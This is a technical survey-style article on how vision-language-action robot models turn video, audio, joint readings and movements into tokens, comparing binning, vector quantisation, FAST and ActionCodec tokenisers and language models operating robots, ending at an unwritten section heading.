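# Turning video, sensor data and movement into tokens for robots and vehicles: how the models generalise and how they fail

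## Turning images, sound, sensor readings and movement into tokens

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that takes in camera images, a written instruction and readings from a robot's joints, and outputs motor commands. Most of these networks are transformers, like the models behind chatbots, and a transformer accepts only a sequence of vectors, called tokens. To use a transformer to control a robot arm or a car, engineers need one procedure that turns video, sound, sensor readings and movement into tokens, and another that turns the network's outputs back into movement. Both kinds of procedure are called tokenisers.

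Gato, the DeepMind system described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was an early attempt to put all of a model's data into one sequence. A year later, Google built RT-2 by taking a vision-language model (VLM), a network already trained on images and text from the web, and training it further to write robot actions as text. Such models are called vision-language-action models (VLAs). *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works from December 2022 to October 2026 and finds that most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters.

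### How a transformer processes tokens

A tokeniser splits text into word pieces, each with an integer code from a fixed vocabulary, and the transformer looks up each code in a table of learned vectors called embeddings. These word pieces are discrete tokens. For a continuous token, an encoder network computes a vector from the raw data without a vocabulary, and a matrix multiplication brings that vector to the same length as the text embeddings. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, counts both kinds as tokens because each fills one slot in the sequence. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses "action token" more loosely, for any guidance a model produces on the way to a movement, including a written plan, program code or a goal image. The narrower sense matters for how the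 network computes.

Each layer of the network has two steps. In the first, called attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to that token's vector. The vector for the word "cup" can then include information from the part of the image that shows a cup. In the second step, a small network transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, each token's vector depends on all the tokens it could attend to, and the model computes its output from that vector. The output is a probability for every vocabulary entry if it is discrete, or a list of numbers if it is continuous.

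Attention by itself ignores order, so designers add information about position. They also choose a mask, which determines which tokens each token can attend to. The mask in π0 divides the tokens into three consecutive blocks for the images and instruction, the robot's state, and the future actions. Tokens can attend to their own block and earlier ones. This lets the VLM process images and text under the same conditions as in its original training, and the robot can reuse the computation for the first two blocks while it works out the actions.

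The model compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the sequence quadruples the number of comparisons. This tightly limits how many tokens a machine can process if it has to act several times a second.

### Images, video and sound

An image encoder cuts a picture into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, and turns each list into a vector. *PaliGemma* (2024) presents the Google VLM that π0 builds on. The model resizes every image to a square of 224, 448 or 896 pixels a side, which gives 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and places these before the text. Computation rises quickly with image size, so some models shrink the grid afterwards. In the Gemma 3 models that *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines, an 896-pixel image gives 4,096 patches, and averaging neighbouring patch vectors reduces them to 256 tokens.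 This happens before the language model processes the instruction, so every part of the image is compressed equally, whether it shows a screw head or a blank wall.

Video can also be compressed over time. *Diffusion-Based Imaginative Coordination for Bimanual Manipulation* (2025) applies the Cosmos Tokenizer, which has continuous and discrete versions, to robot recordings. Given 1 + T frames, the tokenizer keeps the first frame as its own time step and merges the rest in groups. It also reduces height and width. With a factor of 4 in time and 8 in each spatial direction, 17 frames become 5 time steps, and a 256 by 256 picture becomes a 32 by 32 grid. This gives 5,120 positions in place of about 1.1 million pixels. Each position depends only on current and past frames, which a robot needs because it can't see future ones.

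*AST* (2021) turns sound into an image before splitting it into tokens. It computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, using a 25-millisecond window that advances 10 milliseconds at a time. It then cuts the chart into overlapping 16 by 16 patches, as if it were a photograph. By its formula, two seconds of audio give 228 tokens. A robot policy can use far fewer. In *Listen Before Act*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarise two seconds in 18 tokens, which combine the output of a pretrained audio encoder with simple measures of loudness and its changes. They also point out that standard VLAs take in no environmental sound.

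A model can represent the audio it receives differently from the audio it produces. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) encodes incoming speech as 25 continuous vectors a second, which preserve more detail than discrete tokens. It generates speech as 25 discrete tokens a second, each from a list of 6,561, so it can select the next sound the same way it selects the next word. A decoder then turns these tokens into a waveform.

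### The robot's own state

Proprioception, a robot's readings of its joint angles, hand position and gripper opening, arrives as a short list of numbers. One way to feed it in is to sort each number into a bin and treat the bin as a word. *Think Proprioceptively* (2026) gives the recipe. Clip the reading q to a range between a low and a high limit, then compute

b = ⌊ (q − low) / (high − low) × (B − 1) ⌋

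where B is the number of bins and the brackets mean rounding down. The token's code is V − 1 − b, with V the size of the vocabulary, so the bins take over entries that ordinary prompts leave unused. Gato bent each reading through a logarithmic curve first, which gives finer steps near zero, and used 1,024 bins with codes just above those for text.

Binning reduces precision. With 256 bins over a full turn, each bin spans about 1.4 degrees, or 17 millimetres at the end of a 70-centimetre arm. The borrowed vocabulary entries also start with embeddings from text training, where they stood for something else, so the model has to learn from robot data that bin 40 lies next to bin 41.

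The alternative is to project the whole list of readings into one continuous token. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches under matched conditions, using π0.5, the successor to π0, on 45 simulated kitchen tasks with 50 attempts each. Without the readings, the model succeeded in 54.6% of attempts. With the readings as binned text, which took about 66 tokens for 16 numbers, it succeeded in 57.7%, and the 95% interval for the gain was 0.2 to 6.1 points. The four continuous designs gained between 1.1 and about 3 points, but their intervals included zero.

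The best method varied by type of task, which the averages don't show. Binned text was best for picking and placing objects (a gain of 7.0 points), while a continuous token placed next to the image and text tokens was best for doors and drawers (a gain of 6.1 points) but slightly harmful for knobs and switches. Binned text also needed much more computation, adding 282 billion operations per decision against 4.3 billion for that continuous token. The intervals cover variation between tasks and attempts but not between training runs, so small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. Still, it seems safe to conclude that no single way of feeding in the state is best for every task.

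### Vector quantisation

Binning works for single numbers. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced a way to turn a whole vector, such as the encoding of an image region or a slice of sound, into a discrete token, and most methods for doing this build on it. It uses an encoder, a decoder and a codebook, which is a learned list of K vectors e₁ to eₖ, all of the same length.

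1. The encoder turns the input x into a vector z.
2. The tokeniser measures the distance from z to every codebook entry and picks the nearest one, e. Its position in the list is the discrete token.
3. The decoder receives e in place of z and reconstructs the input from it.

Suppose the codebook holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances to the three entries are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65. The first is the smallest, so the token is 1 and the decoder uses (1, 0). The difference between (0.9, 0.2) and (1, 0) is permanently lost.

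Training runs into a difficulty at step 2. A network learns by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each part would change the error, and picking the nearest entry is a jump that has no useful gradient. Van den Oord and colleagues simply copy the gradient from the decoder's input back to the encoder's output, as if the lookup had not taken place. The codebook then receives no training signal from the reconstruction, and the loss needs extra terms:

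L = −log p(x | e) + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β ‖z − sg[e]‖²

Here sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and trains the encoder and decoder. The second, the codebook loss, moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the entry, so that the output cannot move away faster than the codebook follows. The 2017 paper used β = 0.25 and found little difference between 0.1 and 2.0. (Its printed formula lacks the minus sign in the first term, which *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) includes.) In the example above, the second term is 0.05 and the third is 0.0125.

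The method compresses data heavily. It reduced an image of 128 by 128 pixels to a grid of 32 by 32 tokens from a codebook of 512, which takes about 43 times fewer bits, and the reconstruction was only slightly blurred. Speech compressed 64-fold kept its words but changed in intonation. In the most extreme test, van den Oord and colleagues compressed a video-game scene into three tokens, or 27 bits in total. The reconstruction kept the layout of the room, but the decoder invented the textures. A good decoder fills in plausible details where the tokens hold no information, so a sharp reconstruction is weak evidence that its details are true.

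### How much data, and what compression loses

A robot arm might have three cameras, each recording 30 frames a second. Dividing a 224 by 224 pixel image into 14-pixel patches makes a 16 by 16 grid, or 256 tokens. The three cameras therefore produce 3 × 30 × 256 = 23,040 tokens a second, or close to 1.4 million a minute. The arm's seven joints, each read 50 times a second, produce 350 numbers a second. Most of the data comes from the cameras, so the images have to be represented with fewer tokens.

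The most common solution is to discard most frames. On robots that run at 50 Hz, π0 computes new actions every half second, using the latest image from each camera. With three cameras, it processes 1,536 image tokens a second, a fifteenth of the full stream. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs observe only the current time step. A single still image does not show which way an object is moving or how fast, and if a cup slips between two images, the model sees this only after it has happened.

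Merging frames does less harm than dropping them, but compressing across time still reduces accuracy more than compressing within frames. In tests on video question answering, *VETO* (2026) reports that a fourfold reduction of tokens within frames lowered accuracy by less than 0.6%, while a fourfold reduction across frames lowered it by 6.8%. The loss depends heavily on how much the picture moves. According to *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026), eight frames of a static view can share one latent (a compressed code) without losing quality, while a moving view loses quality as more frames share one. This implies that the wrist camera, which moves with the gripper and has the closest view of the contact, is the hardest to compress.

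Tokenising images also loses fine detail. *RefTok* (2025) found that the Cosmos Tokenizer distorts lettering, faces and small patterns. Some detail is lost before any tokeniser runs. If an image 224 pixels wide covers a metre of table, each pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres, so a 2-millimetre connector pin is less than half a pixel wide.

### The policy and how it learns

The function that maps what a robot observes to what it does is its policy. In the notation that Kadam and Parsa use, a VLA models

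π(Aₜ | oₜ), with oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]

where Iₜ stands for the camera images at time t, ℓₜ for the instruction and qₜ for the robot's state. Aₜ is an action chunk, a run of H future actions that the model predicts at once. In π0, H is 50, so on a 50 Hz robot a chunk covers one second; the robot carries out the first 25 actions and then computes a new chunk. Chunks allow a slow model to control a fast robot, and they reduce the build-up of small errors from one decision to the next. In exchange, the robot moves for half a second without consulting its cameras.

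The policy is a probability distribution because there is often more than one right action. If half the demonstrators steer round a bottle on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements leads into the bottle, whereas a model that outputs a distribution can pick one side.

Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning. People operate the robot by remote control, the system records observations and actions, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more probable given the recorded observations. Formally, training maximises the average of log π(Aₜ | oₜ) over the data. It needs only demonstrations, without a reward signal or a model of physics, but it may need many of them. π0 used about 10,000 hours.

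The objective has two well-known weaknesses. First, it trains the model to match the demonstrator only in situations the demonstrator reached. Skilled demonstrators seldom make mistakes, so the data contain few examples of recovery, which is partly why Black and colleagues mix in lower-quality recordings. Second, it rewards a correct action whatever cue the model used to predict it. Human movements are smooth, so the last half second of motion predicts the next half second well. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies with access to their own recent movements learned to continue them and neglected the scene. This shortcut works on recorded data but can fail in closed loop, where the robot's own actions determine what it observes next.

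### Shared format and shared meaning

Putting all data into one sequence gives it a shared format, but the transformer architecture doesn't guarantee shared meaning. With shared meaning, similar events get similar embeddings whatever type of data they arrive in, so the embeddings of the word "pour", a video of pouring and the joint movements of pouring are close together. Much of the hope for VLAs depends on this, because a model with shared meaning could apply what it learned from web text and pictures to movements it has rarely practised.

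Even images and text, which have far more paired training data than robot actions, are not fully aligned, a problem researchers call the modality gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that in models that embed pictures and captions in a common space, the two sets of embeddings occupy separate cones, with some directions shared and others specific to one kind of data. VLMs such as PaliGemma also process image and text tokens differently, even though the tokens share one sequence. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) finds that image tokens in these models change little from layer to layer while text tokens change continuously, and that early layers mostly build up the text context, while visual information is used later.

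This affects behaviour as well as geometry. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with pictures of the same things. Accuracy dropped in every model, by 4.2% for the best, Gemini 3 Flash, and by up to 47.4% for the worst. The longer input did not explain the drop.

*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026), however, compared language models, VLMs and a model trained to produce actions from commands, and found that their representations had partly shared geometry even though the models were trained separately. It is less clear how far this similarity extends. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that much of the apparent agreement in overall structure is a by-product of network size and disappears after correction, while agreement about which items are near neighbours remains. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used larger and more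 realistic data and found agreement only on coarse structure.

*Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) argues that VLA designers judge an action representation by how accurately it reproduces movements, and assume without testing that it preserves the link between movement and language. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) trains this link explicitly by aligning action tokens with the VLM's features. When its developers reconstructed movements from the vision-language features alone, the direction of motion was close to correct, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.95 (1 is perfect, and the action encoder itself reached 0.99). The size of the error grew most in tasks such as inserting a plug or pressing a button. So even after explicit alignment, the vision-language features capture roughly what kind of movement to make, and the fine detail has to come from robot data.

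### New conditions, and the competing views

A robot that repeats its demonstrations in the same scene has not shown that it generalises. Generalisation covers several abilities. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) sort changes to a task by whether they alter the image, the instruction or the movement an expert would make. Most tests in the field fall under six kinds of change.

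| What is new | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A different table surface or lighting | Image |
| Layout | The carrot starts in another place | Image, movement |
| Wording | "The orange object" for "carrot" | Instruction |
| Object | A zucchini replaces the carrot | Image, instruction, movement |
| Task | "Rotate bottle" after training on "pick bottle" | Instruction, movement |
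| Body | Another arm or gripper | Image, movement |

The last row concerns the embodiment, the roboticists' term for a particular body with its joints, gripper and cameras. A test is zero-shot if the model faces the new condition without further training on it. Success in one row is weak evidence of success in the others, since a policy that is unaffected by a new tablecloth can still reach for the carrot's old position after the carrot has been moved. In their own robot trials, Gao and colleagues found that open-source VLAs often struggled with changes to the instruction, despite all the text in their pretraining. This is what one would expect if it is easier for text and robot data to share a format than to share meaning.

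Researchers disagree about which representation gives a model the best chance of passing such tests. One group bins or compresses actions into discrete tokens, so that a language model can produce movement the same way it produces text. A second adds a separate module, called an action expert, that generates continuous actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into a valid movement step by step. A third argues that video teaches how things move and text does not, so it starts from a video generator and trains a world-action model, which predicts future images and actions together. A fourth objects that all these approaches lack the touch, force and sound that contact with objects depends on.

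## The case for writing actions as discrete tokens

A VLM already produces discrete tokens, and one group of researchers wants to use this ability for movement with as few changes as possible. If an action is written as a short string of tokens from the model's vocabulary, the model can learn to control a robot by predicting the next token, just as it learned to answer questions about pictures. Robot data then train the same weights, with the same loss, as the web data did. What the model learned about strawberries, company logos or the word "smallest" should therefore be available when it predicts a movement.

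Scale is another argument for discrete tokens. Brohan, Brown and colleagues point out in *RT-2* (2023) that the best VLMs learn from billions of images and tokens, an amount robot data are unlikely to reach soon. A policy that is also an ordinary language model can draw on what was learned from that larger dataset, and its developers can swap in a better language model when one comes out.

### From Gato to RT-2

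Gato showed in 2022 that the format works. According to *A Generalist Agent*, one network learned 604 tasks with a single set of weights, and the context determined whether it produced text, button presses for a video game or torques for a robot's joints. However, Brohan, Brown and colleagues note in *RT-1* (2022) that on real robots it learned in effect only one task, stacking coloured blocks.

Google's RT-1 was small (35 million parameters) but had far more robot data, with about 130,000 demonstrations of over 700 instructions, collected on 13 robots over 17 months. Three times a second, it sorted each of 11 action variables into one of 256 bins. It succeeded 97% of the time on instructions from its training set.

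PaLM-E (2023), also from Google, was a large pretrained language model that took in images and robot data and wrote plans as text. In such systems, separate controllers carry out each step, and the RT-2 team objects that those controllers learn nothing from the web.

RT-2 joined the two approaches. Its developers trained two VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, to reply to an instruction with eight integers, such as 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. The first integer controls whether the episode ends, the next six give the change in the gripper's position and rotation, and the last gives how far it opens. PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, but in PaLM-E the developers overwrote the 256 least-used tokens to represent the integers. They also kept web data in the training mix, of which robot data made up between half and two-thirds.

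To test whether knowledge from the web transferred to the robot, they gave it instructions that depend on concepts missing from the robot data, such as pushing a can onto a picture of a heart or moving a banana "near the sum of two plus one". The table shows percentage success rates on real robots.

| Model | Instructions seen in training | New objects, backgrounds and settings | Web-knowledge instructions |
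|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 92 | 32 | 17 |
| RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion parameters) | 91 | 62 | 60 |
| RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion parameters) | 93 | 62 | 40 |

RT-2 is hundreds of times larger than RT-1, so this comparison mixes the effect of pretraining with the effect of size. A further experiment helps to separate them, and pretraining clearly had the larger effect. A five-billion-parameter RT-2 succeeded in 42% of attempts under new conditions when it started from the VLM's weights, but in only 9% when it started from random weights. Keeping web data in the training mix raised the 42% to 44%. At 55 billion parameters, it raised success from 52% to 63%.

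RT-2 learned no motions beyond those in the robot data, and it did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. Its developers expected this and attribute it to the narrow range of skills in their dataset. The result is good evidence of transfer to new wording, objects and surroundings, but not of transfer to new physical skills.

### Why binning fails at high control rates

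RT-2 kept RT-1's bins, and so did OpenVLA (2024), an open-source model with seven billion parameters. If 256 bins cover the gripper's position along a one-metre table, each is 1,000 / 256 ≈ 3.9 mm wide, and if the decoder returns the middle of the bin, the command can be off by up to 2 mm. If the bins instead cover the change in position since the last command, with a range of 5 cm in either direction, each is 0.39 mm wide and the error is at most 0.2 mm, which is fine enough for most tasks.

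Using one token per variable per time step causes problems at high control rates. A seven-variable arm needs 35 tokens for a second of movement at 5 Hz, but a two-armed robot with 14 variables needs 700 at 50 Hz. Successive tokens for the same variable also become nearly identical. If the gripper crosses the table at 10 cm a second, it moves 20 mm between commands at 5 Hz, or about five of the wider bins. At 50 Hz it moves 2 mm, about half a bin, so the correct token is the same as the previous one roughly half the time. A model can then reach a low loss by copying, while hardly using the camera images.

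In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by training a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four given points and varying only the number of time steps, from 25 to 800. The curves were no more complicated at 800 steps, yet the error rose steeply, and eventually the model just repeated its first value. They explain this by proposing that a token contributes to learning in proportion to the information it adds to the tokens before it. For a smooth movement, that added information falls towards zero as the steps get shorter. This would also explain why OpenVLA did well on datasets recorded at 3 to 5 Hz but struggled with DROID, a large dataset recorded at 15 Hz in many real settings.

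### FAST: compressing the movement first

*FAST* compresses movement before training, much as JPEG compresses a photograph. Its tokeniser processes one second of movement at a time.

1. It rescales each variable so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become −1 and 1.
2. It applies a cosine transform, which rewrites the variable's values over that second as a sum of cosine waves. Low frequencies describe the overall shape of the movement, and high frequencies describe sudden changes.
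3. It multiplies each wave's coefficient by 10 and rounds to the nearest integer. Most high-frequency coefficients become zero.
4. It writes the integers in a single line, with the lowest frequencies of all variables first, so that the model predicts the overall shape before the details.
5. It applies byte-pair encoding, the procedure that forms word pieces in text, which merges frequent runs of integers (including long runs of zeros) into single tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024.

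Suppose a variable rises steadily over four time steps: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8. Its discrete cosine transform coefficients, with the usual scaling, are 1, −0.446, 0 and −0.032. Multiplying these by 10 and rounding gives 10, −4, 0 and 0. Dividing by 10 and inverting the transform then gives 0.24, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.76, so two non-zero numbers reproduce the four values fairly well. The saving grows quickly with longer sequences, as the token counts for one second of movement show.

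| Dataset | Variables | Control rate | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 Hz | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 Hz | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 Hz | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts | 14 | 50 Hz | 700 | 53 |

Except at the lowest control rates, the token count stays close to 30 per arm, which suggests that it reflects how complicated the movement is.

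The same model learned to clear a table and fold shirts with FAST tokens, but made no progress on either task with binned actions. A policy trained on DROID with FAST tokens could carry out simple tabletop tasks in unfamiliar scenes on three university campuses. Trained on the same 10,000 hours of data, the FAST version of π0 matched the original, which generates continuous actions, and used a fifth of the GPU hours. Physical Intelligence built both models, so the baseline is less likely than usual to be unfairly weak.

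In the DROID tests, the continuous version of π0 often ignored the instruction, and the FAST version followed it more closely. This is the most interesting result for the argument about pretrained knowledge, but Pertsch and colleagues left a detailed study of the difference for later.

FAST needed about 750 milliseconds to compute one second of movement, compared with 100 for the continuous version, because it generates 30 to 60 tokens one at a time, and each passes through the full two-billion-parameter language model. None of the test tasks required quick reactions, so the delay did not lower the scores.

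### Learned codebooks

FAST uses the same cosine waves for every robot, but a tokeniser can also learn its units from recorded movements by vector quantisation. VQ-VLA (2025) does this in several rounds. It replaces the encoded movement with the nearest entry in a codebook, then replaces the remaining error with the nearest entry in another codebook, and so on. FASTer (2025) uses the same residual method, and its policy generates tokens in blocks to save time.

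With *M²Tok*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) split each encoded vector into eight parts and gave each part its own codebook of 256 entries. The eight codebooks have 2,048 entries in total, no more than an ordinary single codebook might have, but their entries can combine in 256⁸ ways, or about 18 billion billion. To compare tokenisers, the team trained the same small policy with each one on 19,200 demonstrations of 12 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. The policy succeeded in 51% of attempts with M²Tok, 45% with VQ-VLA, 24% with binning and 17% with FAST. Replacing M²Tok's eight codebooks with a single shared one lowered its success rate to 34%.

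On a real robot, without further training, the lead over VQ-VLA was 20 successes to 17 out of 60 attempts, which is too small to be strong evidence of an advantage. When Xu and colleagues ran their policy with vLLM, a standard program for running language models, its speed rose from 8.2 to 56.2 Hz, which gives some support to the argument that robot policies can use language models' tools.

A codebook normally decodes each token into the same movement everywhere. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SA-VLA* that the right movement depends on the position of the arm. Their tokeniser computes a scaling factor w from the robot's state, divides the action by w before quantising it, and multiplies by w again after decoding, so one token can produce different movements in different states. They report 56% success on the same 12 RoboTwin tasks, against 29% for the strongest earlier tokeniser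 in their comparison. Their tokeniser achieved most of that gain even without the state input, reaching 51% when the policy generated tokens one at a time. The state input mattered more when the policy generated all tokens at once, raising success from 43% to 56%.

With *X-Tokenizer*, a policy learns to predict discrete codes during training, which shapes its internal features, but a separate module generates continuous actions at run time. The tokenizer aligns its codes with a VLM's features and was trained on 2.4 million recordings from 17 families of robot arm. The first level of codes captures the kind of movement, and the deeper levels capture the details. Using these codes instead of FAST tokens in the same role raised the score on a test of visual and language understanding from 75.7 to 85.9, and on long tasks from 61 to 69.25. These gains support discrete tokens as a training target,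 but they leave open whether a robot should also output its actions as tokens.

### Actions as plain digits

The simplest option needs no special tokeniser. VLA-0 (2025) leaves the VLM unmodified and has it write action values as ordinary numbers. Some researchers go further and describe movements in sentences. *ActionCodec* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists VLA-0 at 94.7% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, slightly above the 93.3% it lists for π0.5 without its pretraining on robot data.

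Writing actions as digits takes many tokens, though. When Dong and colleagues had their own model write raw numbers, eight time steps took 312 tokens and 12.7 seconds to generate, and the model succeeded in 49.6% of attempts. The gap between 49.6% and 94.7% suggests that this format's success depends heavily on the rest of the training recipe.

### What makes an action token easy to learn

Most designers of tokenisers had tried to reproduce the recorded movement as exactly as possible. Dong and colleagues asked which properties help the policy learn. Let C be the tokens, A the actions, V the images and L the instruction. The average training loss then splits into two parts:

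loss = D(P_data ‖ P_θ) + H(C | V, L)

The first part is the distance between the model's predictions and the true distribution of tokens, and training can reduce it. The second part is the uncertainty about the tokens that remains even for someone who knows the image and the instruction. No amount of training removes it, but a different tokeniser can. It splits further:

H(C | V, L) = H(C | A) + I(C; A) − I(C; V, L)

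H(C | A) is the uncertainty about the tokens once the action is known, and it is zero for any tokeniser that always encodes the same action the same way. I(C; A) is the information the tokens carry about the action, and I(C; V, L) is the information they share with the image and instruction. A good tokeniser keeps I(C; A) as small as accurate movement allows and makes I(C; V, L) as large as possible. The equations are exact, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that improving any one term may not give a better robot, so they tested each idea.

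Two action chunks that start one time step apart describe almost the same movement. Their overlap rate is the share of positions at which their tokens match. The team built three codebook tokenisers that differed only in the strength of an extra training loss, which pulls the codes of slightly different actions together. Each used 16 tokens per chunk and a vocabulary of 2,048. They used each tokeniser to train a small VLM (256 million parameters) on ten LIBERO tasks.

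| Tokeniser | Overlap rate | Reconstruction error | Success after 500 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain codebook | 26% | 0.020 | 8.2% |
| Medium overlap | 40% | 0.029 | 12.4% |
| High overlap | 70% | 0.028 | 33.4% |

FAST reached 2% at the same point. The high-overlap tokeniser kept its lead over the plain codebook later in training, although it reproduced movements less accurately. All three used every codebook entry, so the high-overlap tokeniser had not raised its overlap by relying on a few codes.

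This doesn't contradict Pertsch and colleagues, who blamed similar tokens for the failure of binning, because they were concerned with repetition *within* a chunk, which lets the model copy. Overlap compares *separate* chunks, and when it is low, two nearly identical scenes have very different target tokens. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because FAST does far better than binning once training is complete, even though its overlap rate is 19% and binning's is 39%.

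The tokens for one chunk can carry at most n log₂ S bits, where n is the number of tokens and S is the vocabulary size. With 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 2,048 entries, the limit is 16 × 11 = 176 bits. Doubling the vocabulary adds only 16 bits, while doubling the number of tokens adds 176. The number of tokens also mattered much more in experiments by Dong and colleagues. With 32 or 64 tokens, policies became more prone to overfitting, apparently because the extra tokens encoded noise in the demonstrations. With too few, the tokeniser lost necessary detail. The researchers settled on 16 tokens and 2,048 entries as a compromise.

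**Errors in earlier tokens.** A model that generates tokens in sequence can predict each one from the scene or from the tokens before it. If it relies on earlier tokens, one mistake can make the later tokens wrong too. To measure this effect, researchers scrambled one token partway through a prediction, let the model continue, and compared the decoded movement with the correct one. The error was lowest with a tokeniser that computes each token directly from the action, with no exchange of information between tokens during encoding. Policies using this tokeniser also learned faster and succeeded more often.

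The team also tried to link tokens more closely to the scene with two training losses. One matched action codes to the text of the instruction, and the resulting policy attended to the objects the instruction mentioned. The other matched each chunk to its neighbour in time, and that policy attended to the demonstrators' habits, such as the exact spots where they grasped things. Both losses raised the overlap rate, so a high rate alone does not show that a policy has learned the right cues.

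ActionCodec combines these choices. The main comparison used one VLM with 2.2 billion parameters and changed only the tokeniser.

| Tokeniser | Time steps per chunk | Tokens per chunk | Time to generate | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning (1,000 bins) | 8 | 56 | 2.6 s | 53.4% |
| Raw numbers as text | 8 | 312 | 12.7 s | 49.6% |
| VQ-VLA | 5 | 4 | 0.7 s | 60.5% |
| FAST | 20 | 24 | 1.5 s | 90.6% |
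| ActionCodec | 20 | 16 | 0.9 s | 95.5% |

ActionCodec's biggest advantage was speed of learning. After 5,000 training steps it had reached 89.5%, compared with 38.6% for FAST. With a 256-million-parameter VLM it scored 92.3%, more than FAST scored with a model almost nine times as large. A variant that generates tokens in blocks reached 97.4%.

The ranking of the other tokenisers is less reliable. FAST scores 30 points higher than VQ-VLA here but 28 points lower in the RoboTwin tests of Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues retrained VQ-VLA on movements from their own benchmark, while Dong and colleagues used the published version. Tests can also easily understate FAST's performance, because its decoder needs a fixed number of coefficients and language models often generate too many or too few. Dong and colleagues padded or cut these outputs to the right length, and found that without this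 repair FAST policies hardly ever succeeded for most of their training.

### What LIBERO leaves untested

All the controlled experiments on overlap, token budget and errors used LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The policies train on these demonstrations and then attempt the same tasks from predefined starting positions. The tokeniser has also trained on LIBERO movements. The experiments therefore don't test new instructions, unfamiliar rooms or different robots. They also don't test the effect of delay, because the simulation pauses while the model computes. On a real robot, a model that needs 1.5 seconds to plan one second of movement has to pause between chunks.

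The scores are also close to 100%. With 50 attempts at each of 40 tasks, or 2,000 in total, a score near 97% has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The gap between the best ActionCodec variant (97.4%) and π0.5 (96.8%), which generates continuous actions, is within that margin.

Dong and colleagues also tested ActionCodec on a real arm that picked up model vegetables. It succeeded in 82.5% of attempts, compared with 75% for π0 and 72.5% for π0 with FAST tokens. When ActionCodec's tokeniser was trained only on that arm's data, the success rate was 74.1%, so the advantage came from its earlier training on other robots. Their most striking result is 82.5% on a zero-shot DROID test, compared with 57.5% for π0.5. But the model that scored 82.5% used ActionCodec tokens the way X-Tokenizer's are used, as a training target for a VLM whose actions come from a continuous module. The result is therefore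 good evidence for the tokens but not much evidence about discrete output.

### How far a text interface reaches

If pretrained knowledge carries over to control, a strong enough language model should be able to operate a robot by writing text and code, without action tokens. Several groups tested this in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which general-purpose models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task for five episodes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, so replaying a memorised routine is unlikely to be enough.

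Scores on real robots have risen quickly. The robotics company XDOF had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra operate a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to a Chinese press report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, ranks language models first and second in its index, ahead of every dedicated robot policy.

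These results are strong evidence that general knowledge is useful for control. They are weaker evidence for action tokens, since the models reached these scores without them. How much a language model can do also depends on what connects it to the robot. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

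Physical skill is still the weak point. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models beat dedicated policies at following instructions and spatial understanding in RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. All four lost to a dedicated policy at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. Like RT-2 three years earlier, one model had trouble with handles. It recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after a prompt told it to use the handles.

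Language models are also slow at this. In one set of RoboColiseum tests, tasks averaged 16.7 planning decisions and 32.5 minutes. That is about two minutes per decision, whereas π0 computes new actions twice a second.

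## The case for generating continuous actions in a separate module

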